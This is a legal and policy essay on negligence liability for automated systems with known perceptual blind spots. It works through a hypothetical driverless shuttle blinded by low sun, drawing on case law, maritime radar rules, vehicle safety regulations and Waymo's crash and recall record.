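Drivers who black out without warning are usually not liable. The California Court of Appeal's *Bashi v. Wodarz* lists decisions going back to 1942, involving a fainting spell, a heart attack and a sneeze.

In England the excuse covers gradual illness as well. A lorry driver for Weetabix, who did not know he was ill, crashed into a shop because a tumour had lowered his blood sugar enough to impair his brain. Lord Justice Leggatt, quoted in e-lawresources' summary of *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), required only the care expected of a competent driver unaware that he might be ill. The driver was not in breach, even though he had already had two minor incidents that day. The Court of Appeal also doubted the reasoning in *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), where a judge had held that a driver who kept some control remained liable for driving badly.

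*Mansfield* is the best precedent for a company whose system degrades without anyone noticing. If a camera's performance declines in a way that nobody could reasonably have noticed, the company resembles the lorry driver. But the driver's illness also impaired his ability to recognise it, whereas mud on a camera does not impair the judgement of the staff who should be inspecting the lens.

The result changes if the driver knew of the condition. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a New York driver had an epileptic seizure and his car killed four children. He argued that he could not have committed a crime while unconscious. The state's highest court replied that the crime lay in driving alone when he knew he was subject to such attacks, though it ordered a new trial because the jury had heard inadmissible medical evidence. In an Oxford student law journal, Pullar calls the equivalent idea in English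 civil cases the "doctrine of prior fault". The shuttle company's fault would similarly lie in a decision it made before the glare reached the camera, so it cannot excuse the collision by showing that nothing could have stopped the shuttle once the image went white.

Knowing of a danger does not make every later accident negligent. Justice Lillie's opinion in *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971) concerns another driver with epilepsy, whose car crashed through the wall of a California bicycle shop and injured one of its owners. His last known seizure had been in 1953, 14 years earlier. He took his medicine, saw his doctor regularly, and drove on condition that the doctor reported to the licensing authority. These precautions compensated for the danger and had worked for a long time, and his doctor believed it was safe for him to drive.

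The shop's owners dropped their negligence claim and argued for strict liability, so the court did not decide whether the driver had taken enough care. It refused to extend strict liability to drivers who fall ill. But Lillie contrasted such drivers with manufacturers and retailers, whose businesses should bear the cost of injuries from defective products. A company that runs driverless shuttles for profit is more like those businesses than like a man driving home from work, even if it sells no product.

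Truck companies have faced similar claims over their drivers' health. Law360's *Ga. Panel Upholds $8.5M Verdict Over Diabetic Driver Crash* reports a 2026 decision against a company whose driver, who had a history of failing to manage his diabetes, ran another truck off the road during a medical emergency. The Georgia appeals court affirmed the verdict, holding that the trial court did not err in admitting certain evidence. That ruling sets no new rule on how carefully employers must monitor a driver's health, so the case mainly illustrates how a jury may treat a documented history.

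An earlier Georgia crash shows why such a history matters. In 2016 a trucker passed out at the wheel and killed Kip Holland. A witness had watched the trucker drive erratically for about two miles before the crash, and he had concealed his medical history on a federal fitness form, according to the Eleventh Circuit (2022). The insurer called the crash an act of God, but Land Line's *Act of God defense after trucker passes out denied in $21M lawsuit* reports that the jury awarded more than $21 million, including $6 million in litigation expenses. The Eleventh Circuit sent the $6 million back for reconsideration.

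An employer is liable for its driver's negligence at work even if the employer was not careless. Software cannot be negligent in the ordinary legal sense, so the woman on the crossing would have to show that the shuttle company's own people were careless. The manual would help her the way a driver's medical records help other claimants.

### Whether the reasons for leniency fit a company

In 1881, the judge and scholar Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the law could not make allowances for people who were merely hasty or awkward, but could for a distinct defect, such as blindness, that everyone recognises as making certain precautions impossible. His reasoning seems to suit a documented blind spot. A low-sun failure that appears in a manual is distinct, and any expert can verify it. If ease of proof were enough, the company would qualify for an allowance.

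But Holmes also wrote that a blind man must consider his infirmity in deciding how to act, and is excused only if he "properly finds himself" in a situation that requires sight. A shuttle is on a crossing at 7:40 because the company scheduled it to be there. Courts can make an allowance for a limitation that is easy to prove, but ease of proof doesn't explain why anyone deserves the allowance.

Two moral reasons explain that better. Disabled people did not choose their limitations, and a standard they could never meet would exclude them from ordinary life. Jacobus tenBroek, a blind legal scholar, argued in 1966 that disabled people have a right to live in the world. That right means little if courts treat disabled people as careless whenever they walk down the street.

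The first reason usually does not apply to a deployer, which could have bought another system, asked for a trial, or kept its human drivers. Some deployers have less choice. A public hospital may have to use the tumour detector that its health service bought for the whole country, and a shuttle company may learn of the blind spot a year after signing a long lease. These limits are relevant to whether the deployer was careless in choosing the system, but less so to how it uses the system afterwards, because the hospital can still have radiologists read the scans on which the detector is weak.

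The second reason fails more clearly. A company that cannot run the seven o'clock shuttle loses some revenue, but a person who cannot go outdoors loses much more. The company could reply that cancelling the shuttle would exclude passengers who cannot drive because of a disability. That is a real harm, and the Hand formula already includes it in the burden of cancelling. It may be a good reason to pay for a driver, but not to expose other people, some of them also disabled, to a shuttle that cannot detect them.

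A blind person who uses AI glasses to describe the street deserves an allowance for her blindness. The glasses serve the same purpose for her as a cane. If they fail to mention a trench and she falls in, a court should ask whether a careful blind person would have relied on them, given what the maker had told her. The maker could not use that allowance to excuse the glasses' failure.

### The case for early use

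The strongest argument for a lowered standard is that new systems improve with use, and the people who benefit from the improvement far outnumber the early passengers. If courts expect too much at the start, companies may never run the service long enough to make it safe.

The shuttle figures used earlier give this some support. The fleet causes 4.4 serious injuries a year over 5 million miles. If ordinary cars would cause 1 per million miles in normal conditions and 2 in low sun, they would cause 5.2 over the same miles, so the shuttles are safer overall despite their blind spot. A standard that took them off the road would then lead to 0.8 more serious injuries a year, not counting the loss of anything the company might have learned.

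But a compensating standard would not force them out of service. The company would spend $600,000 to put human drivers in charge during low sun, and it would keep the rest of the service. The fleet would then cause 2.8 injuries a year. If a precaution cost so much that the service had to close, the lost service would count as part of the precaution's burden, and the Hand formula might not require it. A lowered standard therefore gives extra protection only to a company that could have taken a worthwhile precaution and did not.

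The company would also still learn most of what it needs with a human driving, because the cameras record the same glare either way and engineers can compare what the software reported with what the driver did. It doesn't need to injure anyone to learn that the cameras fail in low sun, because that is already in the manual. Leniency makes more sense for a blind spot that nobody could have found, and negligence law already excuses the company in that case.

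One part of the argument remains. The company may invest too little in learning how to handle glare, because it pays the full cost of early accidents but receives only part of the benefit if competitors copy its solution. A government could correct this with a research grant or a subsidised trial, which would spread the cost across everyone, whereas a lowered standard would leave it with the woman with the broken leg.

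Learner drivers show that a society can encourage learning without lowering the standard of care. People become competent drivers by practising, so the public has good reason to let beginners drive. English law allows this with a supervisor, learner plates and compulsory insurance, but Mrs Weston was still held liable for hitting the lamp post.

### Radar and safe speed

For decades, seafarers have followed a rule that compensates for the limits of machine perception. Radar let ships detect each other in fog, but it also made captains more willing to keep up their speed. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* detected each other by radar off Nantucket but still collided, killing about 50 people. The *Andrea Doria* had been travelling through fog at nearly 22 knots.

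The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep to a safe speed, at which it can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within an appropriate distance. Rule 6(b) lists additional factors that a vessel with working radar must consider. Most of these factors have counterparts for the shuttle's cameras.

| What a vessel using radar must consider | Counterpart for the shuttle |
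|---|---|
| The radar's characteristics, efficiency and limitations | The manual's warning about low sun |
| Constraints of the range scale in use | How far ahead the cameras can resolve a person |
| Effects of sea, weather and interference on detection | Glare, rain and dirt on the lens |
| The chance that radar will miss small vessels or ice at an adequate range | Children, wheelchair users and people in unusual clothing |

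The rule can also work in the operator's favour. Its list also includes the more exact assessment of visibility that radar makes possible, so a crew with a good picture of the surrounding traffic may sometimes justify a higher speed than a crew without one. But the crew may not choose a speed as if the radar detected everything.

Rule 7(c) forbids assumptions made "on the basis of scanty information, especially scanty radar information". Rule 7 also requires a crew in doubt to treat a risk of collision as existing. An empty patch on the radar screen may be open water or a wooden boat that reflects the signal poorly.

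Some arithmetic shows why a report of nothing deserves this suspicion. Suppose someone is on the crossing 5% of the time, and the shuttle's software misses 20% of people in low sun but only 0.1% in other conditions. Assume it never reports someone who is not there. When it reports a clear crossing in ordinary light, the chance that someone is on it is about 1 in 19,000. In low sun the same report leaves a chance of about 1 in 96:

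(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0104

A shuttle that treats the two reports alike is making an assumption from scanty information.

### Stopping within sight

A simpler version of the safe-speed rule applies to motorists. In several American states, including Pennsylvania and Ohio, a driver must be able to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead". Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. If fog halves that distance, the driver must slow down, even though the fog is nobody's fault.

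The rule is severe if taken literally. According to *Being a Safer Pedestrian*, Allegheny College's safety advice for students, drivers at night first see a pedestrian in dark clothes from about 55 feet, but a car at 20 mph needs at least 64 feet to stop. Few drivers go that slowly on an unlit road. Courts have therefore made exceptions for sudden emergencies and for obstacles that are very hard to see. In *Morris v Luton Corporation* (1946), the English Court of Appeal declined to treat the principle as a rule of law, so in England a breach is only evidence of negligence.

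For a shuttle, the relevant distance is the one at which the system reliably detects a person in the present conditions, which may be much shorter than the distance a human could see. Call it *r*. If the shuttle travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and slows at a rate *a*, it can stop in time when

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *r*

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the highest permissible speeds are:

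| Distance of reliable detection | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 40 metres | 53 km/h |
| 20 metres | 36 km/h |
| 10 metres | 25 km/h |
| 5 metres | 17 km/h |

If the cameras reliably detect people at 10 metres in glare, the shuttle may travel at up to 25 km/h, but it should go slower to leave a margin for wet roads and people who step out suddenly. If the cameras cannot reliably detect people at any useful distance, the shuttle should not drive itself.

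### A rule for machine perception

Combined, the sea and road rules suggest what a compensating standard would require of a deployer:

1. Find out how well the system perceives in each condition it will meet.
2. Let it act only as fast, and with as little checking, as its perception in the present condition justifies.
3. Do not treat "nothing detected" as proof that nothing is there when the system is known to be weak.
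4. If nobody can tell which condition applies, assume the worse one.

A hospital can apply the same rule to a tumour detector that does badly on patients who have had lung surgery. It would identify those patients before running the detector and would not treat a clear result as a reason to delay a full reading of their scans. It could rely on the detector more for other patients.

The main practical difficulty is measuring *r*. The statement "The cameras can miss pedestrians in low sun" doesn't give its value. To be 95% confident that the shuttle fails to detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people at 10 metres, the company would need about 3,000 runs at a dummy, with the dummy detected every time. At 12 runs a morning, that would take 250 clear mornings. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs, or 25 mornings, which is feasible for a small operator. To show anything stricter, a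 small operator would need the supplier's data, simulations, or results pooled with other operators. Somebody must also decide which miss rate counts as reliable, perhaps by comparison with human drivers.

No single value of *r* will suit everyone on the crossing. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Honda and the Mazda had an effectively zero distance of reliable detection for someone in reflective strips at the tested speed, so a rule applied literally would have kept both cars off the road at night. A workable rule has to specify whom it protects, including people the system is known to detect badly. Otherwise the company could nominally comply by measuring *r* with a dummy that is easy to detect.

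The shuttle must also recognise when its perception has worsened. It can predict low sun without using the cameras, but fog and mud are harder. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested often confidently described images they had never received, and such a model cannot be relied on to report that its view is poor. The driver in *Mansfield* was excused because he did not notice his own impairment, but a company that knows its system may not notice its own failures is on notice to check for them by other means.

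Ships' radars often include a performance monitor for this purpose, because a radar with a failing transmitter can show an empty sea. A shuttle company could similarly use road signs that its vehicles pass on every trip. If the cameras usually detect a sign at 40 metres but one morning detect it only at 15, the shuttle should slow down and someone should inspect the lens. This check costs little, but it would miss a fault that stops the cameras detecting people but not signs, so the company would still have to test them with a dummy from time to time.

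## Fixed standards of performance

A compensating standard is hard to apply until someone has measured how well a system perceives people in each condition. A fixed standard avoids some of that work because it is the same for every system. It can be based on a technical test or on human driving, and a human benchmark can apply to each event or to a fleet's average results. The shuttle company could meet one of these standards and fail another.

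| Fixed standard | What counts | Likely result for the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Technical test | Whether a shuttle stops for a mannequin in set conditions | Pass, if the test leaves out low sun |
| Human benchmark for each event | Whether a careful human driver would have avoided this collision | Fail, if a careful driver would have seen the woman or slowed down |
| Human benchmark for average results | Whether the fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do | Pass |

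### A braking test for new cars

The United States has a test for pedestrian detection. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. In the pedestrian tests, the car must stop without touching a mannequin, in both daylight and darkness.

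That November, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests and denied the petitioners' other requests. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029 unless the deadline changes.

The result of a test like this is hard to dispute, because the car either hits the mannequin or stops, and the manufacturer can find out which before selling any cars. The Honda and the Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's study hit a mannequin in most of their night-time trials, so cars that behaved the same way in the official tests would fail.

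But a test covers only the conditions its designers chose. The daylight tests in Standard 127 exclude driving towards or away from a low sun, presumably because glare would make the results hard to repeat. A car could therefore pass them all and still have the shuttle's blind spot. The tests also would not reveal that a car ignores people wearing reflective strips, unless the mannequin wore them. Under American law, meeting a federal vehicle standard also does not exempt anyone from liability at common law.

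### Careful and competent drivers

Great Britain has chosen a human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to assess the performance of the whole fleet each year. They must frame the principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The law already holds human drivers to that standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains.

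The latest version of the statement is a draft, which the Department for Transport published in June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) said comments would close on 9 September and expected the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier suggested three possible safety standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The department chose the competent and careful driver as a minimum. It considers this stricter than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents thought it was still too low for a machine. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

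Nobody has clearly defined careful and competent driving either, so the draft consists of ten principles that mostly describe behaviour. Several are relevant to documented blind spots. A vehicle should adapt its driving to the weather, operate only within its design limits, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

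If a shuttle's cameras could not pick out pedestrians against a low sun, driving normally in those conditions would not satisfy these principles. The shuttle might satisfy them by slowing down enough or not running at that hour. The level of safety is fixed, but each vehicle can reach it in its own way, much as the Pennsylvania court expected a blind pedestrian to meet the ordinary standard with the help of a cane. The principles guide regulators and would not bind a court in a negligence claim, but a judge might treat them as evidence of reasonable care.

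The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects that early fleets will not drive enough miles in Britain to show whether they meet such a target, and that collision figures will arrive too late to help with authorisation.

### A model driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive cars on motorways and similar roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Its guidance describes a model human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger, such as a car cutting in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then reaches full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, over the next 0.6 seconds. If this driver would have avoided a collision, the system should avoid it too.

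If another car cuts in and the gap closes at 36 km/h, the model driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision. A system therefore fails if it hits a car that cut in 25 metres ahead, but not if the car cut in 15 metres ahead.

The model makes no allowance for poor cameras. It deals with other vehicles changing lanes or braking, so it would need additions to apply to the woman on the crossing. Someone would have to decide how far ahead a careful driver can see a pedestrian against a low sun, since people also find this difficult. A broader UN regulation on automated driving uses the same general standard of a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, if adopted.

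### Judging each crash or the whole record

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in vehicle safety, would judge automated vehicles as courts judge human drivers, one crash at a time. They propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a person, and hold the manufacturer liable for its negligence. If a careful human driver would have stopped for the woman, the manufacturer would be liable. She could prove her case with video of the crossing, without needing an expert to find a defect in the software.

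*A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld, 2017) proposes instead to judge a system by its overall performance in testing before sale. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, so a court that faults the software's driving in one crash is in effect judging how the whole fleet drives. If the system proved sufficiently safe in those tests compared with conventional vehicles, and the manufacturer adequately warned of the remaining risk, a crash would not by itself make the manufacturer liable. The manufacturer would still be liable for programming errors, and for designs that failed to treat bystanders' safety as equal to that of passengers.

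The main disagreement is over whether the crashes that a system prevents should count in its maker's favour. Geistfeld would count them, but Widen and Koopman would not. Ordinary law supports Widen and Koopman, since a taxi firm with excellent drivers still pays when one of them runs a red light and causes a crash. Such a firm can afford this because it has fewer crashes to pay for.

That comparison has limits. A driving system might prevent many of the accidents that people cause without being careless, but make a few mistakes that no careful person would make. Its maker could then owe more in damages than a taxi firm whose drivers injure more people.

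Crash-by-crash judgment still seems better for a documented blind spot. A test average weights low sun only by its share of the test miles, which the supplier may choose. Both proposals mainly concern manufacturers, so the shuttle company would still face a negligence claim over its timetable.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a liability rule for developers of foundation models that falls between ordinary negligence and strict liability. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without expert evidence or other proof of what the developer did wrong. The jury could find the developer negligent on that basis, but would not have to.

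American courts already allow similar inferences. Many states accept an obvious malfunction as evidence that a product was defective. In negligence cases, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes.

Ramakrishnan thinks that courts may eventually need a more specific test for AI, and suggests two that they could use separately or together. They could ask whether the model did something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional wrong. Or they could ask whether it violated a clear safety expectation that its user or a third party held. Either test would help claimants who cannot find an expert willing to testify, since many specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access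 to their models.

The proposal is aimed at chatbots and AI agents, but the test based on expectations would suit the case of the woman on the crossing. People expect a vehicle to stop for someone on a crossing, and a warning in a manual she never saw does not change what she expects. The test based on unlawful conduct would probably not help her, since the shuttle did nothing resembling an intentional wrong. The doctrine would matter most if nobody had documented the blind spot. Here, the manual already gives her a good way to prove what the supplier knew.

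### What an average hides

Suppose that, according to road statistics, human drivers in the region cause 1.2 serious injuries per million miles. The shuttle fleet causes 0.88, which makes it 27% safer on average. But in low sun the shuttles cause 10 injuries per million miles and human drivers cause 2. The fleet's average is good because 96% of its miles are in ordinary conditions, where the shuttles are safer than human drivers.

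The 27% also depends on which human drivers the company chooses for comparison. The regional figure might include late-night driving, when more drivers are drunk and the shuttles are not running. Human drivers covering the same miles in the same conditions as the shuttles would cause 1.04 injuries per million miles, which reduces the fleet's advantage to 15%. If careful and competent drivers would cause only 0.8, the fleet is more dangerous than they are.

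A company can improve its average without fixing anything. If the shuttle company added 5 million miles of service in ordinary conditions, its overall rate would fall from 0.88 to 0.69, but people crossing the road in low sun would be in as much danger as before.

Judging each condition separately would prevent this, but it takes a lot of data. A fleet that has caused no injuries must drive about 3/*R* million miles before anyone can be 95% confident that its true injury rate is below *R* per million miles. To show that it was safer than human drivers in low sun, where *R* is 2, the company would need 1.5 million injury-free miles. At 200,000 low-sun miles a year, that would take seven and a half years. Small operators would have to rely on trials with a dummy instead.

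### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven enough miles for its average crash rates to be informative. The company's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or 841 fewer, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The Department for Transport cites an earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo that covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

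The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers a broader category, crashes serious enough to report to the police, and counts 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles.

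Waymo's benchmark is everybody who drives in those areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Some critics consider that too easy to beat, including Streetsblog USA in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which a stricter benchmark made little difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

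Waymo's comparison has other limits that are harder to remove. It leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also says these figures do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It decides that through a separate process before releasing software.

Injury figures for driverless cars are harder to interpret because empty cars have no occupants who could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from several operators and found that about half of the driverless vehicles in crashes had no passengers. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

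Jang also cites a study of 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. In most matched conditions, these vehicles were less likely than human-driven ones to have an accident, but at dawn and dusk they had accidents 5.25 times as often. The study combined driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so it does not show that Waymo has this weakness. Waymo's published tables cannot show whether it does, because they break down results by city and crash type but not by light.

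### The school buses

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stay stopped while the bus displays its signals. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopped or slowed for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and set off again. Although this was a prediction error rather than a perceptual blind spot, it tests the argument from averages equally well.

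Waymo traced the problem in October and updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses and decided to recall the software, which was on 3,067 vehicles. By then the company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district asked that Waymo's cars stop operating when children are usually picked up and dropped off, a more limited precaution than a ban. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted the request in an email to Waymo. Waymo believed its software fix was sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

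*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether Waymo's fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March.

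Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). An incident that same month shows that such comparisons depend on which human drivers are the benchmark. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin bus. It sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, received the wrong answer and drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car did not do badly compared with the drivers around it, but a careful and competent driver would have stayed stopped, as Texas law requires.

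### Whether a good average excuses a known failure

People who would judge by average performance can point to the injuries that a suspension would cause. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, if the school district's request had shifted 100,000 miles a month from Waymo to human drivers, it would have caused about 0.27 more injury crashes a month, or roughly one every four months. The school-bus incidents had not injured anyone. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, argued for judging these technologies on data from millions of miles, not on overreactions to an isolated incident.

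This is a strong argument against banning Waymo's cars but a much weaker reason to leave a known fault alone, because a company can often correct or avoid the fault while the rest of the service continues. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes a recall of up to 3,791 Waymo systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo did not yet have a permanent remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. The shuttle company could similarly put drivers in charge during low sun and keep the rest of its service. This would cost much less than the harm it would prevent.

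Good average performance is a reason to run a service, but whether the operator may leave a known fault uncorrected depends on how burdensome a correction would be and how much harm it would prevent. A surgeon who saves more patients than any colleague is still negligent if she leaves a swab inside one of them, because she could have counted the swabs and saved just as many people.

The school bus case became harder when incidents continued after the update, because Waymo could no longer point to it as a sufficient precaution. The company might have had to take a cruder measure, such as routing cars away from known bus stops at certain hours, which would lengthen some journeys but keep the safer cars on the road. If no such measure worked, it would have to choose between tolerating the fault and suspending the service. The cars' average safety would then matter again, because the injuries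 caused by a suspension would count against suspending.

### Fixed and compensating standards compared

A technical test is the clearest standard for a company to plan around. A human benchmark leaves more room for dispute, and a compensating standard requires the company to predict which extra precautions a court will expect. But clear rules become outdated. Dickinson warns that rules written for one technology can lock in early designs, and that agencies are slow to revise those rules because their procedures are cumbersome. The tests in Standard 127 date from 2024 and will not bind most manufacturers until 2029.

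A human benchmark applied to each event treats victims most equally. It gives the woman on the crossing the same protection at sunrise as at noon, however few people cross at that hour. A fleet average gives her no protection. A compensating standard requires extra care at sunrise, but it could still leave a small group, such as the wheelchair users, unprotected if courts apply it through the Hand formula.

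The effect on innovation depends on how strictly regulators apply a fixed standard. If they refuse to count slower speeds or shorter hours, they may keep out a vehicle that simple precautions would make safe. A company that already meets a fixed standard also has little reason to improve. Under a compensating standard, the shuttle company would have good reason to look for cameras that work in low sun, because they would save it the $600,000 a year it would otherwise spend on drivers.

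Companies can game all of these standards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An operator that has to meet an average can improve it by adding easy miles. A compensating standard may discourage a company from looking for blind spots, whereas a failure counts under a fixed standard whether or not anyone has documented it.

Human benchmarks are also too lenient for machines that can do better than people. The shuttle starts to brake 0.3 seconds after detecting someone, while the model driver in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, that gives the shuttle more than 9 extra metres in which to stop. If a child ran out and faulty software used up the extra distance, a human benchmark might excuse a collision that the shuttle should easily have avoided. Ordinary negligence law need not excuse it, because reasonable care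 depends partly on what the company could have achieved at little cost. A court could treat careful human driving as the minimum and expect more from a company whose vehicles can cheaply do better.

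## Warnings and human supervision as the precaution

A compensating standard calls for extra precautions where a system is weak, and two of the cheapest are warning people and having someone supervise the system. The shuttle company could copy the manual's sentence about low sun into its staff handbook and put an attendant on board with a stop button. If a shuttle then hit the woman on the crossing, the company would say it had disclosed the limitation and told someone to watch for it.

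This defence helps some defendants much more than others. A car maker can blame a customer who looked away while driving, because the customer is a separate party with their own share of the fault. The attendant, however, is the shuttle company's employee, and an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Proving that the attendant was looking at a phone would therefore prove the woman's case against the company. The company needs to show that the attendant took reasonable care and that the supervision arrangement was itself reasonable.

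### What has to go right

A warning or an alert prevents an accident only if four things are true:

1. It reaches the person who can act on it.
2. It is specific enough for that person to know what to do.
3. It comes in time.
4. That person can notice what the machine has missed.

*Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965) was decided on the first of these. Workmen digging a trench in a London pavement laid a long-handled hammer across it as a barrier. Sighted people could see the hammer, but a blind man with a white stick tripped over it, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because blind people often walk alone in cities and the board should have expected one. A notice in the shuttle company's handbook would similarly fail to warn an agency worker who covered the early shift without ever seeing the handbook.

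A supervisor can train attendants to slow the shuttle by hand before each crossing on the eastbound leg on clear mornings until 8:30, and can check that they have done so. Attendants told only to "stay alert at all times" have nothing different to do at 7:40 a.m. than at noon.

Time is often the hardest condition to meet for a moving vehicle. A shuttle travelling at 40 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop once the brakes are on. Suppose the attendant expects the shuttle to stop for the woman, and reacts only when it is 21 metres from her and still not braking. If the attendant takes 1.15 seconds to press the button, the delay assumed for the model driver in UN Regulation 157, the shuttle will hit her at about 32 km/h. To avoid the collision, the attendant has to decide to brake when the shuttle is at least 33 metres from her, before the software has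 done anything visibly wrong. At 15 km/h, 8 metres is enough, so an attendant is far more useful on a slow shuttle than on a fast one.

Glare may also affect the attendant, who is looking into the same sun. A supervisor watching the shuttle's camera feed from a control room is in an even worse position, because the feed shows the same white patch.

The English Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 takes a similar approach to dangerous premises. Under the Act, a warning does not by itself protect an occupier unless it was enough to make the visitor reasonably safe. The Act would not govern a collision on a public road, but a judge deciding what reasonable care required there would probably apply a similar test.

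### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

In American product cases, a clear warning does not excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have removed the danger. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* states this rule explicitly, and the Supreme Court of Texas adopted it in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. The tyre had a label prohibiting this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. A divided court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because competitors already used a stronger design for the wire hoop that holds a tyre on its rim.

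The dissenters were right that the mechanic could have avoided the accident by reading the label. But people skip, misread and forget labels, and a manufacturer knows this when it chooses between a label and a stronger hoop. Under the older *Restatement (Second)*, sellers could assume that people would read and obey warnings.

The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion for a deployer. Take the invented shuttle figures again, with two serious injuries a year in low sun at $1 million each. Suppose attendants would cost $400,000 a year and prevent 0.8 of those injuries, while human drivers would cost $600,000 and prevent 1.6. Attendants would be worth their cost, but replacing them with drivers would prevent another $800,000 of harm for another $200,000, so a company that stopped at attendants would be negligent.

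Warnings are most valuable when nobody can remove the danger at a reasonable cost, or when the person warned can easily avoid it. The supplier's warning about low sun was useful because the shuttle company controls the timetable and could schedule around those hours.

### Why a bystander never accepted the risk

Someone who knowingly and freely accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it. The woman on the crossing did not accept the danger knowingly or freely. Nobody warned her, although the supplier had warned the company, which may have warned its attendants.

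Suppose a shuttle company put up a sign at a crossing reading "Driverless shuttles may not see you in low sun." A pedestrian who read it would know about the danger, but walking past the sign would not mean she had agreed to accept the risk of being hit. English law also prevents a business from using a notice or contract term to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so even a passenger who clicked "accept" in the company's app could sue.

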